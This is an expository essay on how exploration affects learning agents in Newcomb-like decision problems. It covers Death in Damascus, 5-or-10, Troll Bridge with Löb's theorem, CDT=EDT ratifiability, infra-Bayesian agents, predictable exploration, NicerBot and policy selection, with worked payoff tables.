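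The theorem applies only if the policy converges, and in some problems it can't. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal and earns 5 on average. An epsilon-greedy agent can never adopt this policy because it always favours one city, so it keeps switching between them. When ε is small, it earns almost nothing, even if it spends half its time in each city overall, because Death knows which city it currently favours.

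A softmax agent can mix evenly if its estimates are nearly equal. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version where going to Aleppo still gives a reward of 5 if Death is there. The best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n counts the rounds, and checked after 5,000 rounds whether the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. An agent that always went there would estimate 5, and one that mixed correctly would estimate about 6.7. Over at least 20,000 runs per setting, the agents converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had an unexplained kink at α = 0.5, which persisted with 510,000 runs at each of several nearby settings.

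Lowering the softmax temperature slowly doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Close to that policy, an action has a higher expected reward when the agent is more likely to take it, so any small imbalance grows. They prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges to it.

Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the agent's choices also never settle in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks moves with the agent's own probabilities. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that has mostly played rock finds that paper has done best, switches to paper, and later switches again. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the share of rock kept rising and falling in ever longer cycles. Five softmax runs didn't settle either.

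An agent may do well without ever settling on one action. Suppose an agent in the 5-or-10 problem can't see the prediction and only keeps an average payoff for each action. If it starts out preferring the 5, its average for the 5 is about 100. The 10s it takes while exploring bring 105, so it soon switches to the 10, but its next 10 brings only 15. That lowers its average for the 10 below 100, and it goes back to the 5. It needs about 17 more exploratory 10s to make up for each 15, which takes about 340 steps, so it usually takes the 5 and averages close to 100. If it starts out preferring the 10, it gets 15 for the 10 and 10 for the 5, and never switches.

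This fits another result from Bell and colleagues, about agents whose exploration fades away in problems with one situation. They show that if the long-run shares of an agent's actions converge, all actions with positive shares must be equally good when the agent takes each of them exclusively. They also list the ways an action that looks good under exploration can end up with a share of zero, one of which is that it does worse once it becomes the agent's usual choice. This doesn't help Garrabrant's agent, because it knows the prediction and so never attributes the lost bonus to the 10.

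### Stable policies and regret

Researchers who study recommendation systems and traffic routing have reached the same distinction in work on performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines a performatively optimal policy as one that earns the most when each policy is judged in the environment it brings about. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would beat it in the environment it brings about. In the 5-or-10 problem, always taking the 5 is optimal and always taking the 10 is stable. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods repeatedly retrained a policy on the environment it had produced, and so aimed for a stable policy that might not be optimal.

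Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what can be guaranteed when the environment may react abruptly to the policy. The learner draws each episode's policy at random from a mixture, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. Mandal proves that a simple learning method always brings the mixture close to local stability. A mixture is locally stable if no other policy would do better on average when we weight each situation by how often the learner's own policies reach it. Global stability uses how often the alternative policy would reach each situation, and in one of Mandal's examples every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. But even global stability tests the alternative in the environment that the current policy produced, without the reaction the alternative would provoke. This test therefore would not reveal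 the missing bonus to the agent in the 5-or-10 problem.

A common measure of learning has the same blind spot. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what another course of action would have earned, and it usually holds everything else fixed. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that picks the first option with probability p earns on average

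1/4 + p/2 + p(1−p)/4.

The agent's actual reward rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. Regret is still lowest at p = 0, because that policy also makes the untaken option worth little.

### When causal and evidential advice agree

Evidential decision theory is supposed to favour one box, so one might expect an evidential agent to avoid this trap. Abram Demski argues in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* that an agent with enough self-knowledge won't. (CDT and EDT are causal and evidential decision theory.)

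In the 5-or-10 problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be one that usually takes the 5 or one that usually takes the 10. Taking the 5 is then strong evidence that it usually takes the 5, and that the bonus is high.

| What the agent knows | Theory | Value of 5 | Value of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its own habits | evidential | 95.5 | 19.5 |
| Nothing about its own habits | causal | 55 | 60 |
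| That it usually takes the 5 | either | 100 | 105 |
| That it usually takes the 10 | either | 10 | 15 |

Once the agent knows its own policy, its action gives it no further evidence about the bonus, and both theories favour the 10.

Demski states this for any problem that one can draw as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One node, D, is the agent's choice of a mixed strategy, which sets the probabilities of its actions. Another, A, is the action. He makes four assumptions:

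1. The agent gives a probability above ε only to actions with the highest expected utility.
2. Every action has a probability of at least ε.
3. The agent knows which mixed strategy it has chosen when it evaluates its actions. This is the ratifiability condition.
4. Nothing except D directly influences A. Demski calls this implementability.

The two theories can disagree only if the action is evidence about its own hidden causes. Any such evidence has to pass through D (the fourth assumption), which the agent already knows (the third). The conditional and causal expected utilities are therefore equal, so the same mixed strategies are consistent under both theories. Both then recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

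The agent already knows how the problem works, so it learns nothing from its random actions. Their only purpose, which is unusual for exploration, is to prevent division by zero in the evidential formula.

A critic could accept the reasoning but reject ratifiability. Fully specified versions of the two theories already have a way of breaking ties, which may not produce the mixed strategy the argument requires. Demski answers with a second version of the argument, in which the agent's choice varies continuously with its beliefs and its self-knowledge is only approximate. If the agent knows the logarithm of each action's probability to within 0.01, seeing its own action changes the odds between any two strategies it considers possible by at most about 2 per cent. As self-knowledge improves, the evidence that separates the theories becomes negligible.

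It also matters that the agent evaluates actions. If it compared whole mixed strategies, the theories could disagree again, because choosing a strategy is evidence about the prediction. Demski replies that an agent can't both know which strategy it will choose and have well-defined expectations conditional on choosing the others. That is a fair point about this formalism, but the agent still loses the same bonus, and Demski himself concludes that agents need another method for such problems.

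Implementability is more doubtful. Demski's later post, *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), calls it the hardest of his remaining assumptions to accept. Philosophers had raised a similar difficulty about slips between choosing an act and performing it. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner who doesn't think his slips depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation. Even full knowledge of these then can't remove a correlation between his slips and the other prisoner's.

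For example, suppose two prisoners have both chosen to defect, each slips and cooperates 1 per cent of the time, and when one slips, the other also slips 90 per cent of the time. A prisoner who has chosen to defect then has an expected payoff of 1.8 if he slips and about 1.0 if he doesn't. Evidential decision theory therefore favours cooperating, even though neither prisoner's slip causes the other's. Private random number generators would prevent this correlation, so the assumption that slips are independent is more plausible for designed exploration than for human error.

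Demski later became much less confident in his general conclusion because of a case called XOR Blackmail. In the usual version, a perfectly reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. A homeowner who gets the letter and pays can infer that there are no termites, but paying doesn't remove any. The letter depends on what the homeowner will actually do, so the case falls outside Demski's framework. He had hoped to say that causal knowledge comes from the experiments an agent can make. He now grants that there seems to be a causal fact here that an exploring evidential agent couldn't learn, though he doesn't know where our idea of it comes from.

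*Dutch-Booking CDT* argues that someone can make a sure profit from an agent whose causal estimate for an action differs from its conditional one. The profit shrinks as the action becomes less likely, so it is negligible for actions the agent almost never takes. A higher exploration rate makes those actions more likely, so the agent can lose more money from the same difference.

### An agent that scores policies

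*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a program that solves simple Newcomb-like problems by evaluating policies directly. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities when it has reasonable probabilities for them. When it has no basis for probabilities, it keeps the possibilities in a set and scores each policy by its worst case among them. The program scores a list of candidate policies, including randomized ones, then picks the one with the highest score and draws an action from it.

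In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor forecasts one box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's average payoff is 10 times this, plus 1 − p for the transparent box.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
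|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Taking one box is therefore better if the prediction accuracy is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy both above and below this threshold. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

These results show less about learning than the comparison with classical agents might suggest. The program receives the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. Its success there seems to come from scoring policies, which any agent with a correct model of the predictor could do. An agent without such a model would need data about different policies, which single random actions don't provide.

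The worst-case scoring matters more in another experiment, where the agent does learn. Two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also has some chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the safe and risky worlds in a set, while an ordinary Bayesian agent gives the risky worlds a prior probability. Neither agent in the table explores deliberately. Regret here is how many fewer points an agent gets, on average, than it would if it knew the true world and followed the best policy.

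| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times as much regret. Adding Thompson sampling to the Bayesian with the wrong prior hardly helps, and catastrophes occur in 64.5 per cent of runs.

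### Environments that simulate the agent

Researchers have also built environments that react to what an agent would do. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of 25 environments that run copies of the agent and base the agent's rewards on what the copies do.

In the benchmark's version of Newcomb's problem, standard learning agents quickly come to take one box. This looks like the opposite of Bell and colleagues' result because the predictor is different. The environment trains a copy on the same experience as the agent, and the benchmark requires identically trained copies to act identically, even if they use random numbers. The copy therefore explores whenever the agent does. The agent finds $1 million when it explores taking one box and only $1,000 when it explores taking both, so ordinary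 learning works. Bell and colleagues note that the problem reduces to a standard one if the predictor forecasts the action and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

Even when the random draws are foreseen, exploration can mislead an agent if its reward depends on what it would do in a situation it isn't in. In Alexander and colleagues' Tempting Button, the agent moves through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, it gets 1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, it gets −1 if it would have pressed a button there and 1 if it wouldn't. Always pressing earns an average of −0.5 per room, and never pressing earns 0.5. Each exploratory press brings an immediate gain, but the penalties come in rooms where the agent's actions don't affect the reward. Over 100,000 steps, a Q-learning agent averaged −0.45, and three neural-network agents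 averaged between −0.50 and −0.24.

Garrabrant's post describes a similar problem for logical inductor agents. A powerful predictor can foresee everything about the agent, including its exploration, except for one random bit that the agent knows. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, taking the 5 only loses money, and when it is 1, the agent can't affect what it would have done otherwise. So it learns to take the 10 in both cases and misses the reward. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player wins more with a strong hand if her opponents believe she would also have bet on a weak one.

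## What if the world punishes exploration itself?

An agent gets misleading data when a predictor can't foresee its random draws. An environment that detects the draws could even make every exploratory action fail. The Troll Bridge decision problem is built on this idea. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying example, and Abram Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as its exploration rule firing.

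In the *Musings on Exploration* version, staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth 0.

### Two predictions that confirm themselves

Suppose ε is 0.02 and an exploring agent tosses a fair coin to choose between crossing and staying. Exploration then causes a crossing with probability 0.01. On the other 98 per cent of occasions, the greedy part of the agent decides. If q is the probability that this part crosses, the agent crosses with total probability 0.98q + 0.01, and only its deliberate crossings succeed. For an agent that conditions on its own action, crossing is therefore worth

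E(U | cross) = 0.98q / (0.98q + 0.01).

| q | Probability of crossing | Value of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | stay |
| 0.005 | 0.0149 | 0.33 | stay |
| 0.0102 | 0.02 | 0.5 | equally good |
| 0.02 | 0.0296 | 0.66 | cross |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | cross |

If the agent predicts that it will never cross deliberately, it expects every crossing to fail, so it stays. If it predicts that it will always cross deliberately, it expects 98 crossings in 99 to succeed, so it crosses. Either prediction turns out to be correct, but the agent averages 0.985 if it always means to cross and 0.495 if it never does.

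There is also a balance at q = 0.01/0.98, or about 0.0102, where the two choices are equally good and the greedy part could randomise. This balance is unstable, because if q is slightly higher, crossing looks better than staying and the agent crosses more, while if q is slightly lower, the agent stops choosing to cross.

To cross, an agent therefore only has to believe that its greedy part crosses slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. For a simple learner that averages its past rewards, the starting estimate matters instead. If its estimate for crossing starts below 0.5, the learner crosses only when it explores and gets 0 each time, so the estimate never rises. If the estimate starts at 0.6 and counts as one past result, the learner usually crosses from the start and keeps crossing. But if its first crossing is exploratory, which happens about 1 per cent of the time, its average falls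 to 0.3 and it too then crosses only when it explores.

Exploring more doesn't help. At any positive exploration rate, an agent that never crosses deliberately finds that all its crossings fail. If ε is above two thirds, even an agent that always intends to cross will rate crossing below staying. Exploring less makes the good outcome easier to reach, since at ε = 0.002 the balance point falls to about q = 0.001. In Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example, forced exploration corrected a misleading estimate because it let a healthy agent try the unusual path. Here exploring is what makes the crossing fail, so the extra data make the estimate worse.

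### Löb's theorem

The agents described so far can cross if they start with the right beliefs. An agent that also reasons logically about itself may refuse to cross regardless of its starting beliefs. The argument for this relies on Löb's theorem, which also led to the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

Take a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a statement P. One might expect the system to prove, for every P, that if P has a proof then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. To prove P, it is therefore enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true. The reasoning is as follows:

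1. Assume the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Arithmetic is rich enough to describe its own proofs, so such statements exist.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove "if L has a proof, then P". It can also check the proof of L, and so prove that L has one. Together these give a proof of P.
3. By the assumption, a proof of P would make P true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
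4. This conclusion is equivalent to L, and the system can carry out every step that led to it. So L does have a proof.
5. The system can combine the last two steps to prove P.

If P is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it means an agent that reasons in such a system can't prove that its own logic is sound.

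### How an agent proves that crossing is bad

In Demski's logical version, an exploring agent knows its own program and the troll's rule. It gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it gives probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if its logic is inconsistent. The payoffs are the same as above. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses this time, the bridge blows up".

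1. Suppose X has a proof. The agent then values crossing at 0. It can also prove that staying is worth 0.5.
2. Suppose the agent crosses all the same. It can't have done so because crossing looked better. Its program leaves two other explanations. Either it was exploring, or its logic is inconsistent, in which case it can refute anything, including that it will cross, and the chicken rule makes it cross.
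3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, so X is true.
4. A proof of X would therefore make X true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
5. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof. The agent finds it and stays, except when it explores.

X is then true, because the agent crosses only when it is exploring. But it is true only because the agent accepted the proof. In terms of the table, accepting the proof forces q down to 0, even if q began at 1.

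Demski claims that the same thing happens to agents that use logical inductors. Such an agent might cross the bridge safely for a long time and apparently learn that it is safe, but it would stop once it found the proof. He omits the details of this case, and other researchers have questioned whether it holds for every logical inductor.

The argument also works without random exploration. In another of Demski's versions, the agent crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility or if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for the second reason. Staying is worth 0, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion −10. The agent again proves that crossing leads to an explosion. Because it treats the explosion as certain, it would refuse to cross even if an explosion were worth −0.000001. With that payoff, an agent that put the chance of an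 explosion at 1 per cent would value crossing at about 9.9.

Demski connects the two versions through a series of small changes to the rule. An agent might take an action if it proves that it won't, if it assigns the action probability zero, if it assigns the action a probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. Each rule keeps the action possible for a reason unrelated to the action's merits, and a troll can punish the agent for acting for that reason.

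Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no bridge. One action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other yields 5. The agent takes the risky action only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. It can't prove this because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it takes the 5, which is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs. But the system also proves that the risky action would yield 0, when one would expect it to leave that undecided.

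Eisenstat wanted to refute a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about what would follow from a false statement. Roughly, the conjecture was that we should trust an implication if it has a proof and the opposite implication has none, or only a much longer one. The example meets this condition, but the implication seems wrong. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a different way to measure proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

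### Is the problem fair?

Diffractor's *Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is no reason to reject exploration. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to find out what an action causes, and the troll specifically targets the ability to use them. Diffractor therefore doesn't think we should require agents to do well on the problem, and adds that one can design a similar troll for most of the usual bandit algorithms.

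| How the agent explores | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|
| It sometimes picks an action at random | when it randomises |
| It overestimates untried actions and occasionally takes rare ones | when it crosses because crossing has been rare |
| It adds a bonus for what an action might teach it | when the bonus for crossing is large |
| It is a curious person | when she feels like trying something unusual |

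In the second case, the agent must also start with an estimate for crossing that is much too low. Diffractor thought that Thompson sampling might be an exception, because an agent that acts on a randomly drawn world has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect. A commenter objected that the draw is random too. Diffractor then accepted that a troll could punish any crossing made when crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action. Suppose the agent thinks the bridge has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Crossing then has an expected value of 0.3, less than the value of staying, but the agent still crosses 30 per cent of the time. This troll blows up the bridge each time, so the agent learns to stay.

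Demski largely agrees about agents that learn only from rewards. If such an agent starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses and keeps crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he therefore sets two conditions for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must fail whatever its starting beliefs, and it must seem that it could simply have crossed. A troll could defeat every reward learner by also punishing any crossing made without a record of earlier safe crossings. But then the agent could never build up such a record or cross safely, so its refusal would be reasonable.

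Diffractor's argument is therefore convincing for the version with the table of values for q, where the failure depends on the agent's beliefs and on a troll designed to exploit its method. It is less convincing for the logical version, where an agent can have excellent evidence that deliberate crossings succeed, give almost no probability to its logic being inconsistent, and still become certain that crossing would be a disaster.

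Some commenters defend even that agent. One puts its reasoning informally: if I cross, I must have proved that it's a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she had better not try it. Demski thinks a player shouldn't treat a move as a sign of her own incompetence before she has worked out where it leads.

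The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly avoid moves that appeal to her on bad days. Demski conceded this, but he still objects if she calls a move stupid only because she expects to play badly after it, and expects that because she calls the move stupid. He also came to think that the agent that acts only on proofs might be closer to the sensible player. But he regards the probabilistic agent's refusal to cross as completely wrong, because that agent could have crossed as a calculated risk.

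The underlying disagreement is about what an action can affect. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory think the agent can reasonably treat the consistency of its logic as depending on whether it crosses, and they conclude that the problem is unfair. Eisenstat thinks the proof runs causally backwards, from the action to what must have led to it, such as a successful search for a proof, and from there to the payoff. In a causal diagram, one finds the effects of an action by cutting the arrows that lead into it, so that the action is no longer evidence about its own causes. Eisenstat notes that there is no good equivalent yet for logical facts.

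Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats smoking as evidence of the lesion may refuse to smoke, although refusing doesn't reduce its risk of cancer. Crossing is similarly evidence of exploration or inconsistency, though a deliberate crossing would cause neither.

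A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doubts that any of this applies to practical agents, because formal logic is brittle and no real agent has perfectly consistent beliefs. Demski replies that the problem affects any agent whose expectations respect logic, including agents that use probabilities. He doesn't expect to meet many trolls, but uses the example to find faults in theories of how an agent should evaluate actions it might not take.

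### What the proposed repairs give up

Dropping the chicken rule and forced exploration would leave the troll with nothing to punish, but it would also bring back the spurious proofs and mistaken beliefs that these rules prevent. Changing the agent's default action doesn't help for long either, because someone can change the troll's rule to match.

Demski's preferred repair is to score an action by the agent's counterfactual estimate of what would happen if it took the action, without calculating this from a conditional probability. The agent may then still rate crossing highly even when it supposes it has proved that crossing is bad. It could still cross because crossing looked good, so the troll might leave the bridge alone. The step from "X has a proof" to "X is true" fails, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski credits Eisenstat with using Troll Bridge to argue for causal decision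 theory on these grounds.

The loosest form of this theory requires only that the estimate for an action matches what happens when the agent takes it. Demski thinks this allows too much freedom because estimates that differ from conditional ones let someone make a sure profit from the agent. Such estimates can also prevent learning. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the small box contains $1 and the large one contains $10 or nothing. An agent that believes its choice doesn't affect the boxes may take only the large box as an experiment and find $10. It then concludes that taking both would have earned it $11, and nothing that happens in that round can prove it wrong.

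Demski would therefore add constraints that bring the two kinds of estimate together with experience but still let them differ in a purely hypothetical case. In Troll Bridge, both estimates could give crossing its full value, and the proof would never appear. He had not yet worked out a concrete theory of this kind when he wrote *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* in 2021. Such a theory would need to let experience lower the estimates, since an agent that kept trusting every bridge would also cross the unsafe ones.

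One of his suggestions is a new kind of conditional bet. If a trader assembles the bet from ordinary shares, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion makes a share in "the agent crosses and gets across" worthless, so the implied value of crossing is zero. The proof need not have this effect on a separate contract that pays out on the result if the agent crosses and otherwise refunds the stake. The drawback is that this is a radical change, because the agent would no longer get its conditional probabilities from the usual ratio, even where that ratio is well defined. It would probably still need the chicken rule.

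*Passing Troll Bridge*, also by Diffractor, changes the betting market instead. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader can buy unlimited shares in a proved statement because it can't lose. If a proof of X appeared, the trader could overwhelm the others and push the estimate for crossing down to zero. Diffractor limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell according to its wealth, so a proof doesn't settle the price at once.

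The designer then adds a wealthy trader, the enforcer, which buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. It spends more as the price falls, up to its whole budget at 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than the 0.5 from staying, so the agent crosses. With ε = 0.02, 98 crossings in 99 succeed, so a trader who sells the enforcer a share for 51 cents loses about 48 cents on average when the agent crosses. The enforcer does the reverse of what the rich trader does in the five-and-ten problem, because its bets make the agent cross, which tests them, and it profits from the results. If the bridge were unsafe, the enforcer would lose money on each crossing and eventually run out, but only after many explosions.

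Diffractor calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution to drop exploration steps. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on statements already proved. Diffractor argues that it still keeps all the good properties proved for the original. The argument also relies on an unproved claim that traders who keep making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost never catch up with it. News of explosions must also not reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings, or the enforcer could go broke before its winnings arrive.

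Demski also objects more generally to any repair that makes an agent take logic less seriously. If an agent ignores a proof, others can profit by betting on what it proves, so the agent would normally improve its beliefs by following proofs more closely. Here that improvement would stop it from crossing, and no principle of good belief explains why it should follow proofs less closely in this one case.

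Probability might provide such a principle. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "has a proof" with "has a probability of at least 0.95". One reason is that doubts add up. If an agent is 95 per cent sure of A, and 95 per cent sure that A implies B, it may be only 90 per cent sure of B, so it can't chain its conclusions as the theorem requires. But an agent that is uncertain about mathematics in general may still become certain once it sees a proof, and the argument against crossing then applies again.

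Another commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it finds the proof, or return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. If it went back to its earlier beliefs, it would either find the proof again or need a record of what to avoid, and it might work out the proof from that record.

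## Can an agent explore in a way that others can predict?

If an agent explores at random and a predictor can't foresee when, the agent never learns from exploring how the predictor would treat a different habit. Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers fixing this directly by letting others predict each experiment.

The simplest version replaces the random draws with a schedule that is easy to predict. In the 5-or-10 problem, with its bonus of up to 100 for a predicted 5, suppose the agent takes the 5 on every hundredth round and the predictor knows this. The agent gets 105 on those rounds and only 10 on rounds when the predictor is sure it will take the 10, so it learns what a predictable 5 is worth.

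### Two obstacles

The agent can usually foresee the schedule as well. Its market gives a probability near 1 that it will take the 5 on round 100, and near 0 on round 101. On each round, the estimate for the action it isn't expected to take is as poorly defined as if the agent never explored. The rich trader from the five-and-ten problem could bet accurately on the 5 in the scheduled rounds and still hold the 5's estimated value near 0 in all the others, without losing money. The agent has a record of getting 105, but the market's estimate for round 101 doesn't have to reflect that record.

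Predictable actions can also invite exploitation. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). If everyone knows that the agent will cooperate this round, an opponent who wants the highest payoff defects, and the agent gets 0. If everyone expects the agent to defect, the opponent still defects, but the agent gets 1, so it learns to defect. Demski adds that an agent exploring in this way would probably also fail to learn when it should randomise. In Matching Pennies, it loses whenever its choice is predictable, and it never learns that a coin toss would win half the time.

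Sometimes predicting an experiment prevents it from taking place. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver takes a stranded traveller to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. *Stuck Exploration* considers a repeated version in which an agent has to learn about the driver from experience. Suppose the agent's exploration rule requires it not to pay the next time it reaches town. A driver who predicts perfectly will leave it in the desert, where it can't carry out the rule. If the rule stays in force until the agent has carried it out, the driver will leave it there every time.

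### NicerBot

To address exploitation, Demski proposes exploring over policies instead of actions. There are far too many possible policies if each can depend on everything the agent knows, so he suggests a smaller set for games in which both players move at once. Each policy in this set takes the agent's estimate of how likely the other player is to cooperate and returns the agent's own probability of cooperating.

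His example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's. Suppose it adds 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, and its estimates are correct.

| Other player cooperates with probability | NicerBot cooperates with probability | NicerBot's average payoff | Other player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.6 |
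| 0.95 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If the other player raises his probability of cooperating by 0.1, he loses 0.1 directly but gains 0.2 because NicerBot raises its own probability by the same amount. Once he reaches 0.95, NicerBot already cooperates every time, so that is his best probability. The small addition makes NicerBot slightly exploitable, but it also removes a bad outcome. Two players who merely copied each other could match at any probability, including 0, where neither ever cooperates, while two NicerBots can match only at 1.

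Demski hoped that an agent would occasionally explore by being NicerBot, and that the other player would see this and cooperate. The agent would get about 1.9 on those rounds instead of the 1 it gets from joint defection, and would start using NicerBot on ordinary rounds too. Exploring over policies also helps with Matching Pennies, because an opponent can predict that the agent will toss a coin but not how it will land.

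He admits that many opponents would not cooperate. Agents that use a logical inductor to calculate either evidential or causal expected utility defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might defect to teach the agent a more generous policy. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with a version of NicerBot that adds 0.4 instead of 0.05. The opponent's best probability of cooperating is then 0.6, which gives the opponent 2.4 and the agent 1.2. The agent still prefers this to joint defection, so it may adopt the more generous version. The opponent loses 0.95 each time it defects against the ordinary NicerBot, but later gains an extra 0.35 every round.

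### Letting an earlier stage choose

Demski deals with an agent that foresees its own exploration by using the fact that a logical inductor's prices improve as it runs. Its early prices may fail to predict an event that is easy to predict for anyone who has thought for longer. If the agent chooses its policy using the early prices, those prices can fail to predict its exploration even though the other players can predict it.

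*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a more precise version. Let P_n be the market's prices at stage n, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as log₂ n. At step n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the market to stage f(n) and finds the policy with the highest conditional expected utility at those prices.
2. It adopts that policy or, on exploration steps, a random one from a list.
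3. It runs the market on to stage n, and the adopted policy turns the prices P_n into an action.

At step 1,000,000, the agent uses the market at about stage 20 to choose a policy, and that policy can use everything the market has computed by stage 1,000,000. Statements that the early market can't predict determine when the agent explores, much as the threshold rule made Garrabrant's agent look random to traders. Every policy on the list therefore has a positive probability when the agent compares them, so its estimates for them are well defined.

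The list has to grow so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it must grow slowly. With too many new policies, the one with the highest estimate would often be one the market had overestimated. If the list grows slowly enough, traders have time to identify the top-ranked policies and profit by betting against them, which corrects the bias.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

A natural test of this method is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and see whether it put $1 million in the opaque box. Whatever the agent finds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this simple argument, so it leaves the box empty. Oddly, the extra computing power appears to leave the agent almost $1 million poorer. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) credits the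 problem to Gary Drescher and a formal version to Vladimir Slepnev.

An exploring agent based on a logical inductor also ends up taking both boxes if its predictor can't foresee the exploration steps. With policy selection, the agent gets the $1 million if the predictor runs the market to stage g(n), which is earlier than n but well after f(n). The predictor can then work out which policy the agent has adopted, including on exploration steps. The agent learns from the early market that the policy of taking one box brings $1 million and the policy of taking both brings $1,000, so it adopts the first. The later market's prices reflect that the box is full, but the adopted policy doesn't depend on them.

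If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 0.95, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time and earn almost $50 more on average than if it always took one box.

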